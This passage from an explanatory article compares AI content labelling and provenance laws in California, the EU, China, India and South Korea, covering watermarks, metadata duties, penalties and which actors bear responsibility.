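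Another problem is that a mark such as Stable Signature is the same in every picture, so it can identify the model but cannot record when the picture was made. Software around the model can add the time, but a user who downloads the model can remove that software. The Act required these details only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", so a fixed mark may be acceptable. The problem does not arise for text-only models, because the disclosure duty does not cover their output.

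The penalty for breaking the Act was $5,000 per violation. Under AB 853, each day of a breach counts as a new violation for AI providers, large platforms and device makers. This rule doesn't mention hosting sites, so they may face much smaller penalties for leaving an unmarked generator online.

The rule for capture devices covers phones and voice recorders as well as cameras. Their disclosures must give the maker, the device and the time, but not the location or the owner's name. The rule is closer to the Pixel's approach of signing every photo than to Apple's optional Reference mode. Makers must comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with established standards.

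### China, India and South Korea

China gives platforms more responsibility than the EU does. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a hidden label in each file's metadata containing the provider's name or code and a reference number. Content that might mislead people also needs a visible label. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

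Chinese platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform detects other signs of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This covers some files that have lost their metadata, though the detection can be wrong. App stores must also check whether generative AI apps can label their output.

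A Chinese service may omit the visible label at a user's request, but it must then explain the user's duty to label the content, and it must keep a private log about the user for at least six months.

India's rules, notified in February 2026, also divide responsibility between services and platforms. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. They must not let users remove the label or provenance data. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer and label the content if it is synthetic. A user's incorrect answer can therefore matter even if the file has no readable mark.

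South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires businesses that develop AI or offer products based on it to indicate when generative AI made the output. They must make this clear to users when sound, images or video are hard to tell from reality. People who only use the products don't have these duties. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

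### "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove"

The August version of California's Act required both visible and hidden disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Young and colleagues at Microsoft object that current technology cannot meet the first part of this requirement. The WARP tests of image watermarks support this objection.

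The second part answers much of this objection. A provider does not break the law when a skilled attacker removes its mark if no feasible method would have prevented the removal. But the qualifier leaves unclear how much quality, speed or money a provider must give up for a stronger mark. The EU's wording is easier to apply because it explicitly takes cost into account and the Code lists the changes to test marks against. SB 1000 may also have changed California's wording when it rewrote the provenance rules.

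Even with the qualifier, the phrase could mislead the public. People who hear that the law requires permanent marks may assume that an unmarked picture is genuine.

California requires platforms to display provenance metadata that follow a recognised standard, whether or not the metadata are secure. Platforms may therefore display metadata that nobody should trust. IPTC fields follow such a standard but are unsigned, and even a signed manifest may come from a compromised PC.

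AB 853 reduces this risk by requiring platforms to display data that "reliably" indicate the use of AI or a capture device, and to show whether a digital signature is available. But it does not define reliability or mention assurance levels. Platforms could meet the duty more safely by basing prominent labels on trusted manifests and keeping unsigned fields available for inspection. The prominent labels would then leave out some accurate unsigned information, such as the labels from Meta's generator.

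### Layers without a duty of their own

The EU and California assign the work as follows:

| Layer or intermediary | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Code encourages developers to help with marking | Indirect, through hosting sites |
| Inference service | Marking and detection | Marking and detection, but not for text |
| Operating system | None of its own | None of its own |
| Trusted execution environment | None | None |
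| Capture device | None | Disclosure by default from 2028 |
| Hosting site | None of its own | Duty from 2027 |
| Platform | Code encourages signatories to preserve metadata | Display and preservation from 2027 |

Apple and Google may still have to mark pictures from the AI tools that come with their phones, because they provide those tools. None of these laws requires the operating system to track a picture from one app to the next, or to record whether someone typed or pasted an essay. This protects users' privacy but leaves gaps in a file's history.

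These laws also do not require an AI service to attest which model it ran. Trusted hardware matters more for California's camera rule, because makers could meet a duty to embed the device's name and the time without storing a signing key in a secure chip. From 2028, many more photographs may therefore state which camera took them, but how well that information is protected against forgery may vary widely.
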